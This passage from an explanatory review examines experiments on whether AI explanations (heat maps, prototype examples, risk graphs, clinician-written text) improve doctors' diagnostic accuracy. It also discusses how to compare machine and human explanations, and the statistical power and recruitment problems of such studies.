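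Even this advantage may not come from better judgement. The scorers generally marked fewer arousals than the hospital had, so accepting more suggestions, right or wrong, would bring most of their totals closer to the hospital's, and they did add more marks with transparent help. Kraft and colleagues conclude that transparent suggestions influenced the scorers more and that, by the consensus standard, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

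The explanations showed that the AI relied most on breathing and pulse, a possible warning sign because the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer said the AI used very different data from a human evaluator, and another wanted it to give brain waves priority. Breathing and pulse often change during an arousal, so relying on them was not absurd. The scorers rated the plausibility of the explanations 8.5 out of 10 on average.

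### Slower and more popular

Sessions with transparent help took roughly twice as long as with opaque help. The median was 36 minutes versus 18 when the AI was available from the start, and 66 versus 38 when it served as a check. The study protocol required scorers to engage with the explanations, and scorers sped up once they had seen a few, so the difference might be smaller in routine use.

The scorers still preferred the transparent version. They rated its usefulness at 9.0 out of 10, against 7.4 for the opaque version, and their trust in it at 8.8 against 7.3. They also found its suggestions easier to verify. Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with minor changes.

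Six of the eight scorers wanted the AI's help from the start, mainly for speed and confidence. Their totals were closer to the hospital's when they scored alone first, though the different recordings may partly explain this. One scorer thought help from the start suited experienced evaluators but was "somewhat tempting for newcomers".

### Reading brain waves in intensive care

Kraft's team used post hoc explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a critic of that approach, helped build an alternative, a network whose explanation is part of its calculation. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the network. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care units use it to detect seizures and similar patterns that can harm the brain.

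The network compares a 50-second recording with stored examples from other patients. It multiplies the recording's similarity to each example by a weight that links the example to one of six categories. In one case, a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430 give a score of 0.392. The network adds up the scores for each category and chooses the category with the highest total. The doctor can see how much each example contributed, but still has to work out what makes two recordings similar, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge.

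Thirteen people were invited or agreed to try the system, and eight completed the test. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, none of them an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings with and without AI, two weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. With AI, they saw the network's probability for each category and one similar example.

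Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved. They also agreed with one another on 62% of recordings, up from 47%.

This gain of 24 percentage points reflects the combined effect of the prediction and the example, because there was no prediction-only condition. Medical Xpress (2024), in a reposted Duke University press release, adds that the participants did better than users of a similar "black box" algorithm in a previous study. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, since the two studies may have differed in many other ways. Barnett and colleagues' network was also more accurate than the earlier black-box network they compared it with, and better predictions alone could have helped the users.

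### What clinicians asked to see

Both of these studies started with an explanation and tested it on users. A Norwegian team developing an AI for cerebral palsy instead started without one, to find out what clinicians would ask for. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the team and three hospital clinicians for 18 months.

Cerebral palsy is a lasting disorder of movement caused by damage to the developing brain. Specialists watch how an infant moves, but usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is between one and two. The AI estimates the risk from a three-minute video of the infant. Its developers had 557 such videos, which researchers had collected over 17 years.

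The team first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations for infants in the hospital's screening programme and waited for questions. The hospital let the clinicians see the predictions only after they had decided on further treatment, to limit any effect on the children's care.

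The clinicians asked no questions about the first infant. The AI put the risk at 1%, and they already agreed it was low. For the second infant, the AI again gave 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned another examination in three months. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked whether she could see "what the model has seen" in the video.

The developers then watched how the clinicians settled disagreements among themselves. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy that her two colleagues had missed. She hardly needed to describe the signs; she replayed a ten-second stretch of the video three times, pointing at the screen, until her colleagues saw them too.

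This gave the team the idea to graph the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. The clinicians could find the stretches with the highest risk, watch them again and judge for themselves. The graph is much like a heat map, but it marks moments instead of areas. It doesn't give a medical reason for the prediction or show the network's internal workings, which the developers had assumed clinicians would want to understand.

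For the third infant, the AI gave a risk of 8%, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague rewatched that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. The graph helped them find a plausible reason for the higher risk and dismiss it. They could not know whether the network had responded to the fist.

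The clinicians seriously disagreed with the AI only about the eighth infant. The AI estimated the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said Hanne. She watched the video again and carried out a standard assessment of the infant's movements, and the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they wanted to watch the child more closely.

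Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted the AI once they could compare its predictions with their own judgement. The study is evidence of what three clinicians needed, but it had no comparison group and did not measure whether accuracy improved. The extra attention to the eighth infant could have been a useful correction or an unnecessary worry, and the 76% figure might have prompted it even without a graph.

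The researchers also warn that clinicians who find something meaningful in a high-risk stretch of the graph may believe that the AI reasons as they do and trust it too much. When its assessment differs from theirs, they may assume that they missed something. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants in the project, and the hospital and university may profit if the system is sold.

### How clinical work differs from a vignette

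The cerebral palsy clinicians had more information than the AI, which had only the video. They had examined the infant, so they could weigh a clenched fist against everything else they had seen. In many image experiments, the doctor and the AI have little more than the same picture. Doctors with more information may need an explanation less, because they have other grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. But an explanation can also show them what the AI has left out.

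Doctors in a clinic can also postpone a decision, as Hanne did by asking to see an infant again in three months. Most vignettes require an immediate diagnosis. Kraft and colleagues cite research by Kasun Amarasinghe and others showing that including realistic options, such as passing a case to a senior expert, can change whether an explanation appears useful.

The mix of cases in clinics also differs from the mix in experiments. Barnett and colleagues tested their users on equal numbers of recordings from six categories, and chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. In data from a second hospital, 60% of the recordings belonged to the category for normal and other patterns, which made up a sixth of the test. Nine in ten infants in the Norwegian screening programme do not have cerebral palsy. An explanation that makes doctors accept more false alarms would do more harm in that programme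 than in a test where half the cases are diseased.

Watching a video again or studying a plot takes minutes that a busy clinic may not have, and Sporsem and colleagues warn that the extra time will disappoint managers who expect AI to save work. A hurried doctor might ignore the explanation and use only the prediction, or feel reassured just because an explanation is there. In Jin and colleagues' study, most of the neurosurgeons usually skipped the optional heat map, even though no patient was waiting. But Hanne pointed out that she would have to answer for the final decision. That responsibility gives clinicians a reason to check, which participants in an experiment lack.

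Repeated use may matter most, because people learn how an AI tends to behave. One of Kraft's scorers came to trust the AI so much that, in a last session with opaque help from the start, the scorer looked only at the stretches it had suggested. The session took five minutes. The AI did well on that recording, and the scorer's total was the closest of the eight to the hospital's. In earlier sessions, where the AI served as a check, the same scorer accepted most of its suggestions, and the number of false marks rose from 156 to 236 by the consensus standard.

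A short experiment can't show how such habits develop over time. Doctors might learn to read an unfamiliar kind of explanation, or learn when the AI tends to fail and no longer need explanations. All seven of Barnett's participants who answered a survey believed the stage with AI had made them better at recognising the patterns. But learning when to trust an AI depends on finding out when it was wrong. A dermatologist may have a biopsy result within days or weeks, whereas a clinician who sees a three-month-old with a predicted risk of 76% may wait a year or more for a diagnosis.

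## Comparison with explanations made by people

In many of the experiments, explanations changed doctors' accuracy by only a percentage point or two. Either the AI explanations were poor, or no explanation could have made much difference. Researchers can find out which by also testing explanations made by people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore write that "an important baseline" is how well human-made explanations help other people do the same task.

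One example is software that gives students hints on their homework. Researchers can judge the hints by the students' scores on a later test. If the software's hints don't raise the scores but a teacher's hints on the same problems do, the software needs better hints. If the teacher's hints don't help either, the students may already know the material.

The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. If a clinician's explanation makes doctors more accurate and the machine's doesn't, the problem is how the machine explains its diagnosis. If neither helps, the task may not benefit from explanations, perhaps because doctors can confirm or reject the diagnosis at a glance without one. Clinicians can also explain badly, so a machine's explanations could help more than theirs.

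### Two kinds of human-made explanation

A clinician can explain their own diagnosis or the AI's. In an own-diagnosis explanation, the clinician examines the case without the AI and gives a diagnosis with reasons, as a colleague would in a second opinion. In a best-case explanation, the clinician learns the AI's diagnosis and makes the strongest case they can for it.

If the AI and the clinician are both right, the two explanations support the same diagnosis and may be almost identical. They differ when the AI is wrong. Suppose it diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with heart failure. An own-diagnosis explanation would give the reader the right diagnosis and cite the enlarged heart and the fluid in both lungs. A best-case explanation would cite a shadow in one lung and the patient's cough, giving the reader a reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

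An own-diagnosis explanation therefore adds a second diagnosis, which could help even without reasons. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group of doctors who see the clinician's diagnosis, without the reasons, next to the AI's. A best-case explanation leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so it isolates the effect of explaining, *E* − *P*. Hospitals need the own-diagnosis baseline to learn whether software can replace a colleague's advice, while developers need the best-case baseline to learn how much doctors could benefit from better explanations of the same predictions.

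In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), three doctors judged diagnoses proposed for 500 patients' complaints. All three agreed with the diagnosis significantly more often when they also saw a language model's explanation for it. The explanations sometimes changed a doctor's judgment from agreement to disagreement, but much less often than the reverse. A clinician arguing for the same diagnoses might be at least as persuasive, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

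If clinicians are allowed to admit that the evidence is thin, their explanations for many wrong diagnoses will be weak. That weakness can warn readers, as some poor explanations did in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, but readers lose this warning if the clinicians are told to sound convincing.

### The same advice under two labels

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to compare human advice with AI advice. Gaube was also the lead author of the haemorrhage preprint. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, in the United States and Canada.

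Each physician read eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. Four of the X-rays, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. About half the physicians were told that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, "Dr. S. Johnson". The advice was always correct. Two X-rays never appeared with arrows, one because it was normal and the other because of a technical fault, so the researchers left both out of the analysis.

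| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of arrows on accuracy | +3.4 points (p = 0.120) | +5.7 points (p = 0.042) |
| Effect of the AI label on accuracy | +3.2 points (p = 0.155) | +4.2 points (p = 0.129) |
| Effect of arrows on rating of the advice (1 to 7) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) |
| Effect of the AI label on rating of the advice | +0.02 (p = 0.812) | −0.04 (p = 0.645) |
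| Effect of the AI label on confidence (1 to 7) | +0.32 (p < 0.0001) | +0.06 (p = 0.497) |

The content was the same under both labels, and one senior radiologist had written all the findings and diagnoses and drawn all the arrows. Any effect of the label therefore comes from what the physicians believed about the source, and does not show whether people or machines explain better. To compare the explanations themselves, researchers would have to keep the label the same and change who or what produced the content.

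In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, a news report on the study, Morton attributes the gains of 5.7 and 3.4 points to the AI label, but they came from the arrows. According to the study's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the ratings in the table hardly differ.

#### What the arrows added

The study measures the benefit of a human-made explanation, which is one side of the comparison. Because the advice was always correct, it doesn't matter here whether the arrows count as an own-diagnosis explanation or a best-case one. The arrows led to about one more correct diagnosis in every 18 X-rays for physicians who were not radiologists.

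The arrows might have produced a larger gain if the physicians without them had received only a diagnosis, because the written findings they also received are already an explanation. Radiologists also had little room to improve. They were right 88.0% of the time without arrows and with the human label, and 94.6% with arrows and the AI label. The arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably more on the hardest X-ray than on the others.

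However, Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. Anything that made physicians more likely to follow the advice would therefore have raised their accuracy. The researchers deliberately gave only correct advice, partly because errors among only eight X-rays might have made participants dismiss the adviser as incompetent. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, some of the advice was wrong, and physicians often failed to reject it.

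The benefit of the arrows is also less certain for advice with an AI label. In the analysis of all the physicians, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.30 when the label named a radiologist and by about 1.3 when it named an AI. The second figure is 2.30 multiplied by 0.57, the further factor for advice with both arrows and the AI label. The difference between the labels may be due to chance (p = 0.139), but the paper's clearest evidence that arrows help comes from physicians who thought the advice was from a radiologist.

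### A cardiologist in place of the AI

Other experiments have used human-made explanations without comparing them with machine-made ones. For example, radiologists drew the boxes for the fictitious ChestAId. In a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, a cardiologist wrote explanations for a simulated AI.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports how the explanations affected accuracy. At a hospital in Siena, 44 cardiology residents and specialists each diagnosed 20 ECGs. The AI diagnosed 70% of them correctly. One explanation for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, cited two signs that a cardiologist can check on the ECG: missing P waves (the small waves before each heartbeat) and uneven gaps between beats.

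Twenty-one participants first gave a diagnosis on their own, answered again after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and gave a final answer after seeing the explanation. The other 23 saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, answered, and then saw the explanation.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who answered before seeing the AI | 45% | 63% | 67% |
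| Experts who answered before seeing the AI | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| Novices who saw the AI first | not measured | 83% | 82% |
| Experts who saw the AI first | not measured | 82% | 82% |

The explanations raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and their overall effect was not significant (p = 0.081), so an explanation is not useful just because a person wrote it. As in other experiments, among participants who answered before seeing the AI, the explanations led those who were initially wrong to accept more correct advice, but also led those who were initially right to give up their answer more often when the AI was wrong.

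The participants who saw the AI first scored surprisingly high. To reach 83% with an AI that is right 70% of the time, novices would have to accept every correct diagnosis and still get 43% of the cases the AI got wrong. The other novices did about that well alone across all the cases, so wrong advice would have done almost no harm. The group that saw the AI first may simply have been better at reading ECGs, but nobody measured how well its members diagnosed without AI.

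#### Sound and flawed explanations

The researchers made 40% of the explanations wrong or partly irrelevant, so the experiment does not measure how much a clinician's best explanations could help. The flawed explanations accompanied four of the nine ECGs of medium difficulty and four of the six difficult ones, but none of the five easy ones. Sound explanations alone might have helped more, especially on the difficult ECGs, where readers needed help most.

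*Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that participants rated flawed and sound explanations almost equally for how comprehensible, appropriate and useful they were (p = 0.791), although "appropriate" included being correct. Cardiologists thus had trouble recognising a bad explanation even when another cardiologist had written it.

The paper also reports how often participants changed their diagnosis after reading an explanation. They did so significantly more often only when the suggested diagnosis and its explanation were both correct. This suggests that good explanations of correct advice may help, but the number of changes does not measure how many more diagnoses were right at the end.

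#### Heat maps in the same project

Cabitza and colleagues also tested machine-made explanations, in a separate experiment with 12 radiologists and 240 MRI scans of the knee. A simulated AI was right for 80% of the scans, and half of its diagnoses came with Grad-CAM heat maps. When radiologists answered before seeing the AI, the less specialised ones were right for 84% of the scans without heat maps and 73% with them. The knee specialists were right for 85% without heat maps and 80% with them. When the AI's diagnosis came first, both groups did 1 or 2 percentage points better with heat maps.

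The two experiments do not establish that the cardiologist explained better than the machine, because they differed in the readers, the disease and the form of the explanation. The radiologists also saw different scans in each condition, and none of the differences between individual conditions in the knee study was significant.

### Scoring heat maps against radiologists' markings

Researchers more often use human-made explanations as an answer key. They ask radiologists to outline the disease on an image, then measure how closely a heat map matches the outline. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, did this for seven kinds of heat map and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

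The program first turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only its strongest areas. Saporta's team then calculated the overlap,

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them.

The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the outlines don't touch. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50 / 150, or 0.33. The team also calculated a hit rate, the share of images in which the heat map's strongest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. A map can score a hit with very little overlap, as one map of fluid around the lungs did with an overlap of 0.08.

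Radiologists do not outline disease identically, so the team asked a separate group of radiologists to mark the same images and scored their outlines in the same way as the heat maps. The scores measure similarity between markings, not whether the markings help doctors diagnose. All seven kinds of heat map did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, generally the best, had an average overlap about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and about three-quarters lower for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

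Developers still use this kind of test. *MedicalPatchNet*, which describes an AI for chest X-rays, scores its maps against the outlines that Saporta's team released. *HybridCATNet*, on detecting pneumonia, reports that its maps had an average overlap of 0.81 with expert markings and that clinicians rated the maps' coherence 4.6 out of 5. Neither figure measures whether doctors diagnose pneumonia more accurately with the maps.

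#### Why a close match may not help

A map that marks what every radiologist would mark gets a high score, but the doctor may learn nothing new from it. Even a perfect outline would not have shown the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study which grade to choose.

The score also leaves out most of the situations where an explanation might prevent an error. Saporta and colleagues compared outlines only where the disease was present and the AI had found it. If the AI reports a disease that isn't there, radiologists have nothing to outline. If the AI marks the right area but names the wrong disease, the map can match the radiologists' outline perfectly and make the mistake more convincing.

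An explanation that matches human markings poorly can still help a doctor by revealing a problem with the AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, one heat map highlighted bones for a supposed pneumonia. It would have scored close to zero against a radiologist's outline, but a method that moved the colour to the lungs would have scored higher and hidden the problem. Developers can also train an AI to match human markings, as Chanda's team did with dermatologists' outlines, so a high score may reflect the training more than the usefulness of the explanation.

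A heat map can be badly placed even when the AI is very accurate. Saporta's network scored 0.97 at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the strongest point of its heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta's team could not tell whether the network relied on other parts of the image or the heat map failed to show the parts it relied on.

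### Few direct comparisons

Very few experiments, if any, have shown doctors both human and machine explanations of the same AI diagnoses and then scored the doctors' own diagnoses. None of the studies described here did. Even strong experiments usually omit the human explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, by Senoner and colleagues, tested only heat maps in its lung-lesion experiment. Spitzer and colleagues compared three kinds of text from a language model but included none written by a radiologist.

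Liedeker and colleagues came closer to comparing human and machine explanations, since their physicians explained each case of lost consciousness themselves before rating the machine's arguments. But nobody used either kind of explanation to diagnose a case.

Their interviews do suggest that a clinician might be better at adapting an explanation to the case and to the doctor receiving it. The physicians disliked seeing the same types of argument for every case, because they expected a complicated or ambiguous case to need a different explanation from a simple one. They also suggested giving less experienced doctors more detail. A clinician can make these changes without special instructions, and a direct comparison would show whether they improve diagnosis.

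### An experiment with both kinds

A direct comparison would need at least four conditions: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with the AI's explanation, and the diagnosis with a clinician's best-case explanation. The AI's diagnoses would have to be the same in the last three conditions. The clinicians who wrote the explanations would know the AI's diagnosis but not whether it was right.

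The AI and human explanations should have the same format, similar length and the same label, so that beliefs about the source can't affect the result. Several clinicians should write the human explanations. One radiologist prepared all the advice in Gaube and colleagues' study, and one cardiologist wrote all the ECG explanations, so those results depend partly on how well one person explains.

Let *E*<sub>M</sub> be doctors' accuracy with the machine's explanation and *E*<sub>H</sub> their accuracy with the human-made one. The machine's share of the human gain is then

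(*E*<sub>M</sub> − *P*) / (*E*<sub>H</sub> − *P*).

A share of 1 means the machine's explanation helps as much as the clinician's, and 0 means it adds nothing to the prediction. The numbers below are invented to show how the measure works. In this example, the AI is right in 80% of cases, and the table includes both kinds of human-made explanation.

| Invented accuracy of doctors | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
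|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 85% | 40% | 76.0% |
| With the machine's explanation | 88% | 38% | 78.0% |
| With a clinician's best case for the AI's answer | 91% | 35% | 79.8% |
| With a clinician's own diagnosis and reasons | 91% | 65% | 85.8% |

The machine's explanation adds 2.0 points overall, the best-case explanation adds 3.8, and the clinician's own diagnosis and reasons add 9.8. The machine's explanation therefore achieves 53% of the best-case gain but only 20% of the clinician's. Most of the clinician's additional gain comes from cases in which the clinician corrected the AI, which no explanation of the AI's answer is meant to do, so the lower percentage does not mean that the machine explained any worse.

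The measure works best for cases the AI gets right. In those cases, the machine's explanation adds 3 points and either human-made explanation adds 6, so the share is 50%. When the AI is wrong, the machine's explanation subtracts 2 points and the best case subtracts 5. The share is then 40%, which looks like a poor result for the machine's explanation even though it did less harm. For these cases, researchers should report the two changes in points instead of the share.

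The ratio also becomes unstable when the gain from the human explanation is small. The ECG explanations added 1 point for experts who answered before seeing the AI. If a machine's explanation added 2 points, its share would be 200%, although chance could easily produce both gains. Even the invented 53% would be imprecise in an experiment of ordinary size. If each gain had a standard error of about one point, as in the melanoma studies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 100%.

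## Recruiting enough doctors

Halving the standard error of a result takes four times as many doctors, and many research groups struggle to find the first few dozen. A melanoma experiment needs dermatologists and a brain tumour experiment needs neurosurgeons, and no country has many of either. These specialists are busy and well paid, so a small fee gives them little reason to spend an evening on test cases. Most experiments therefore depend on goodwill, personal contacts or companies that keep lists of willing doctors.

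### How researchers find doctors

For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda's team emailed dermatologists in their own network and others whose addresses were on the websites of university clinics and the International Society for Dermoscopy. They also included dermatologists from private clinics. In return for taking part, dermatologists were credited as collaborators on the paper. The study ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and ended with 76 dermatologists. Seven ethics committees gave approval, some of them probably for the collection of patients' images, which came from several clinics.

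Spitzer and colleagues recruited radiologists through MSI-ACI, a market research firm that has panels of medical professionals and paid the participants itself. With one ethics approval, they ran the experiment in 11 days. But of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check, and two were duplicate entries. The researchers lost 35% of their recruits, which left 101 to divide among four groups.

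Xu and colleagues recruited primary care physicians through contacts at Boston Medical Center and Stanford University and through four online services for health professionals. Staff of all four services are among the preprint's authors. In 12 weeks, they recruited 153 physicians whose data they could use, about 13 a week, along with 320 medical students. For the lay experiment, they recruited 623 participants in six weeks, about 100 a week, through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies.

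Each of these routes attracts a particular kind of doctor. People listed by a dermoscopy society are especially interested in dermatoscopes. In the melanoma group's 2024 study, people with that interest gained the most from explanations, so the 2025 recruits may have benefited more than typical dermatologists would.

Online recruitment also makes it hard to know how carefully participants are working. Spitzer's team made them spend at least ten seconds on each case, and Xu's team removed people who averaged less than ten seconds or more than five minutes per image. These limits guard against the most careless work, but a radiologist can still spend ten seconds on a scan without reading the 189 words of explanation beside it.

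Pay may affect how much effort doctors put in. Spitzer's team offered no bonus for accuracy, to keep the incentives close to those of medical practice, whereas Kayser's team paid the top fifth of its participants double. If doctors skim the explanations because nothing depends on their answers, an experiment will understate both the good and the harm that explanations can do.

### How many readers a small effect needs

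The power of an experiment is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose *n* doctors each diagnose both with the prediction alone and with an explanation added. Let *d* be the true average change in their accuracy divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so the true average change is *d*√*n* standard errors from zero.

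A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Results scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must be at the threshold for significance, which puts the true effect 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero:

*d*√*n* = 2.80, so *n* = (2.80 / *d*)².

In the eye-tracking study, *d* was 0.29. The formula gives (2.80 / 0.29)² ≈ 93 readers, or about 95 after correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation.

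With 76 dermatologists, an effect of that size is 0.29 × √76 ≈ 2.5 standard errors from zero. The power is roughly 70%, so the same study would miss the effect about three times in ten. The power was below 30% for the 25 dermatologists who wore the dedicated eye tracker, so a non-significant result was likely in that group even if explanations helped them as much as the others.

These figures assume that the true effect is the measured 2.8 points. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more readers. Dividing 2.8 by 0.29 gives a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, which can be used to calculate how many readers other effect sizes would require.

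| True gain from explanations | Readers needed for 80% power | Power with 76 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 30 | 99% |
| 2.8 points | about 95 | 70% |
| 1.7 points | about 255 | 33% |
| 1 point | about 730 | 14% |

The 1.7-point gain in the third row is the average from the group's two melanoma studies. If that is the true gain, the 2025 study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

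### Differences between groups

In the radiology and skin-disease experiments, different doctors saw different explanations, so the researchers had to compare groups of doctors. The precision of those comparisons can be calculated from the published 95% confidence intervals. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so its width divided by 3.92 is the standard error. Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives the smallest true difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

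| | Chain-of-thought against diagnosis only (radiology) | Text against prediction only (skin disease) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.3 to 14.2 points | −20.7 to 4.4 points |
| Width | 13.9 points | 25.1 points |
| Standard error | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |
| Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | about 10 points | about 18 points |

Both studies could reliably detect only effects that were unlikely from the start, because few experiments with doctors have found that explanations change overall accuracy by as much as 10 points, let alone 18.

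The radiology trial found a statistically significant difference of 7.2 points. If that is the true effect, a repeat with groups of the same size would reach significance only about half the time.

Low power also makes significant results too large. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a difference had to reach about 7 points to be significant. If the true effect was 4 points, every significant result from a trial of this size would be at least three-quarters too large. Readers who see mainly the significant results of small studies will therefore overestimate the effect of explanations.

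Questions about subgroups and wrong advice are even harder to answer. Fifty-seven of Spitzer's radiologists described themselves as general radiologists, or about 14 for each of the four groups. Xu's physicians each saw only two or three wrong predictions. An experiment barely large enough to detect an overall effect is unlikely to show whether explanations protect doctors from the AI's errors.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

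A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, though they may be equally compatible with a large one. In Xu and colleagues' study, the difference between text and the prediction alone was not significant, but the interval includes a loss of 20 points and a gain of 4, so a hospital could not responsibly conclude that text makes no difference.

Chanda and colleagues' 2024 melanoma study also found no significant gain, but its estimate is much more precise. The gain of 0.9 points, with a p-value of 0.34, implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 3 points, so a large benefit is unlikely for those clinicians and images.

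To show that explanations make no practical difference, researchers should first set the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 3 points in either direction, the 2024 study just meets it. The skin-disease study could not have met it, whatever its average difference, because its interval is 25 points wide and the allowed range is 6. To fit within that range, Xu's team would have needed more than 17 times as many physicians, even if the two groups had gained exactly the same amount.

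### Most studies are smaller

The experiments with 76, 101 and 153 doctors are large for this field. The 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had 1 to 118 participants, with a median of 10, and about two-thirds had ten or fewer. If accuracy varied as much as it did among the melanoma readers, an experiment with ten doctors would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were almost 10 points.

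The 51 studies had 861 participants in total. The largest had 118, none of them experts. The other 743 would be just enough for one melanoma experiment that could detect a one-point gain.

Ud Din's team rated only eight of 51 studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. They rated 13 as moderate and 31 as high, which brings the total to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice. The ratings depend heavily on how many clinicians each study recruited. The team automatically rated a study as high-risk if it had fewer than ten, and as moderate at best if it had 10 to 19. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary and based them partly on research on expert panels and interviews. Ten or twelve people may be enough to cover the range of opinion in that kind of research, but detecting a small change in accuracy takes far more.

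A low risk of bias also doesn't mean that a study tested whether explanations improve diagnosis. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians, which could not show any effect on their diagnoses. The study of 118 non-experts was the only one of the 51 to combine random assignment to separate groups with a power calculation made in advance. Going by the review's descriptions, only two of the eight compared how accurate doctors were when they saw just the AI's prediction and when they also saw an explanation: Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons and Rezaeian and colleagues' study of breast ultrasound.

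Of the 51 studies in the review, 34 explicitly measured decision-making, mostly as diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din's team classed only 12 as controlled experiments, in which clinicians did diagnostic tasks under different conditions. Another ten combined tasks with interviews or asked clinicians to think aloud.

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed a wider range of studies, covering all kinds of medical data and both patients and professionals as users. They write that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, so researchers divide their attention between accuracy and outcomes that are much easier to collect from a few participants.

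Their selection process also shows how often researchers do without suitable users. Of the 274 papers on healthcare applications that they examined in detail, 84 had no user study. They rejected another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training evaluating a system for predicting breast cancer. Only 82 papers met all the criteria. The review also excluded explanations written by people, so it cannot supply the missing comparisons between human and machine explanations.

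### Getting more from each doctor

The most effective way to reduce the number of doctors needed is to have each one read cases both with and without the explanation, so that differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. If the correlation between doctors' scores in the two conditions is *r*, this paired design needs only (1 − *r*) / 2 times as many doctors as a comparison of two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs 50 doctors instead of 200, although each has to read twice as many cases.

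The published results suggest how much pairing can matter. The radiology comparison had 47 readers across two groups and a standard error of 3.5 points. With the same number of readers, the paired melanoma design would have had a standard error of about 1.4 points. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since telling melanoma from a mole is simpler than naming any disease from a scan.

In a paired design, doctors may improve with practice, so researchers have to randomise the order of the conditions. Researchers who want doctors to forget the images between sessions also have to persuade them to return weeks later, and some won't. Spitzer and colleagues recommend paired designs for future studies, provided that researchers deal with learning and carry-over between conditions.

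Showing each doctor more cases also reduces the number of doctors needed, but only up to a point. The melanoma readers' scores changed by different amounts, partly by chance, because each score was based on only 16 images, and perhaps partly because explanations helped some readers more than others. If all the variation were chance, doubling the images to 32 would cut the number of readers needed from 95 to about 48. If half of it came from real differences between readers, the number would fall only to about 71.

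Longer sessions also tire doctors or drive them away, so the melanoma group stopped at 16 images. Kayser's participants read 80 X-rays each, but they had to judge only one suggested finding per image.

Researchers can shorten the task by removing questions, as the melanoma group did when it dropped its ratings of confidence and trust. Leaving out the patient's history also saves time, but it makes the task less like clinical practice, where doctors weigh an explanation alongside everything else they know.

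Adding doctors does not make up for a shortage of cases. All the radiologists in Spitzer's trial read the same 20 cases. A thousand more radiologists would give a very precise answer for those cases, but explanations might work differently on others. Researchers can reduce both problems by giving different doctors different sets of cases, as the melanoma group did with three sets of 16 images.

#### Sharing the work

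With public case collections, such as HAM10000 and the quiz that Spitzer's team used, researchers don't have to find patients with confirmed diagnoses, but doctors or the AI may have seen the cases before.

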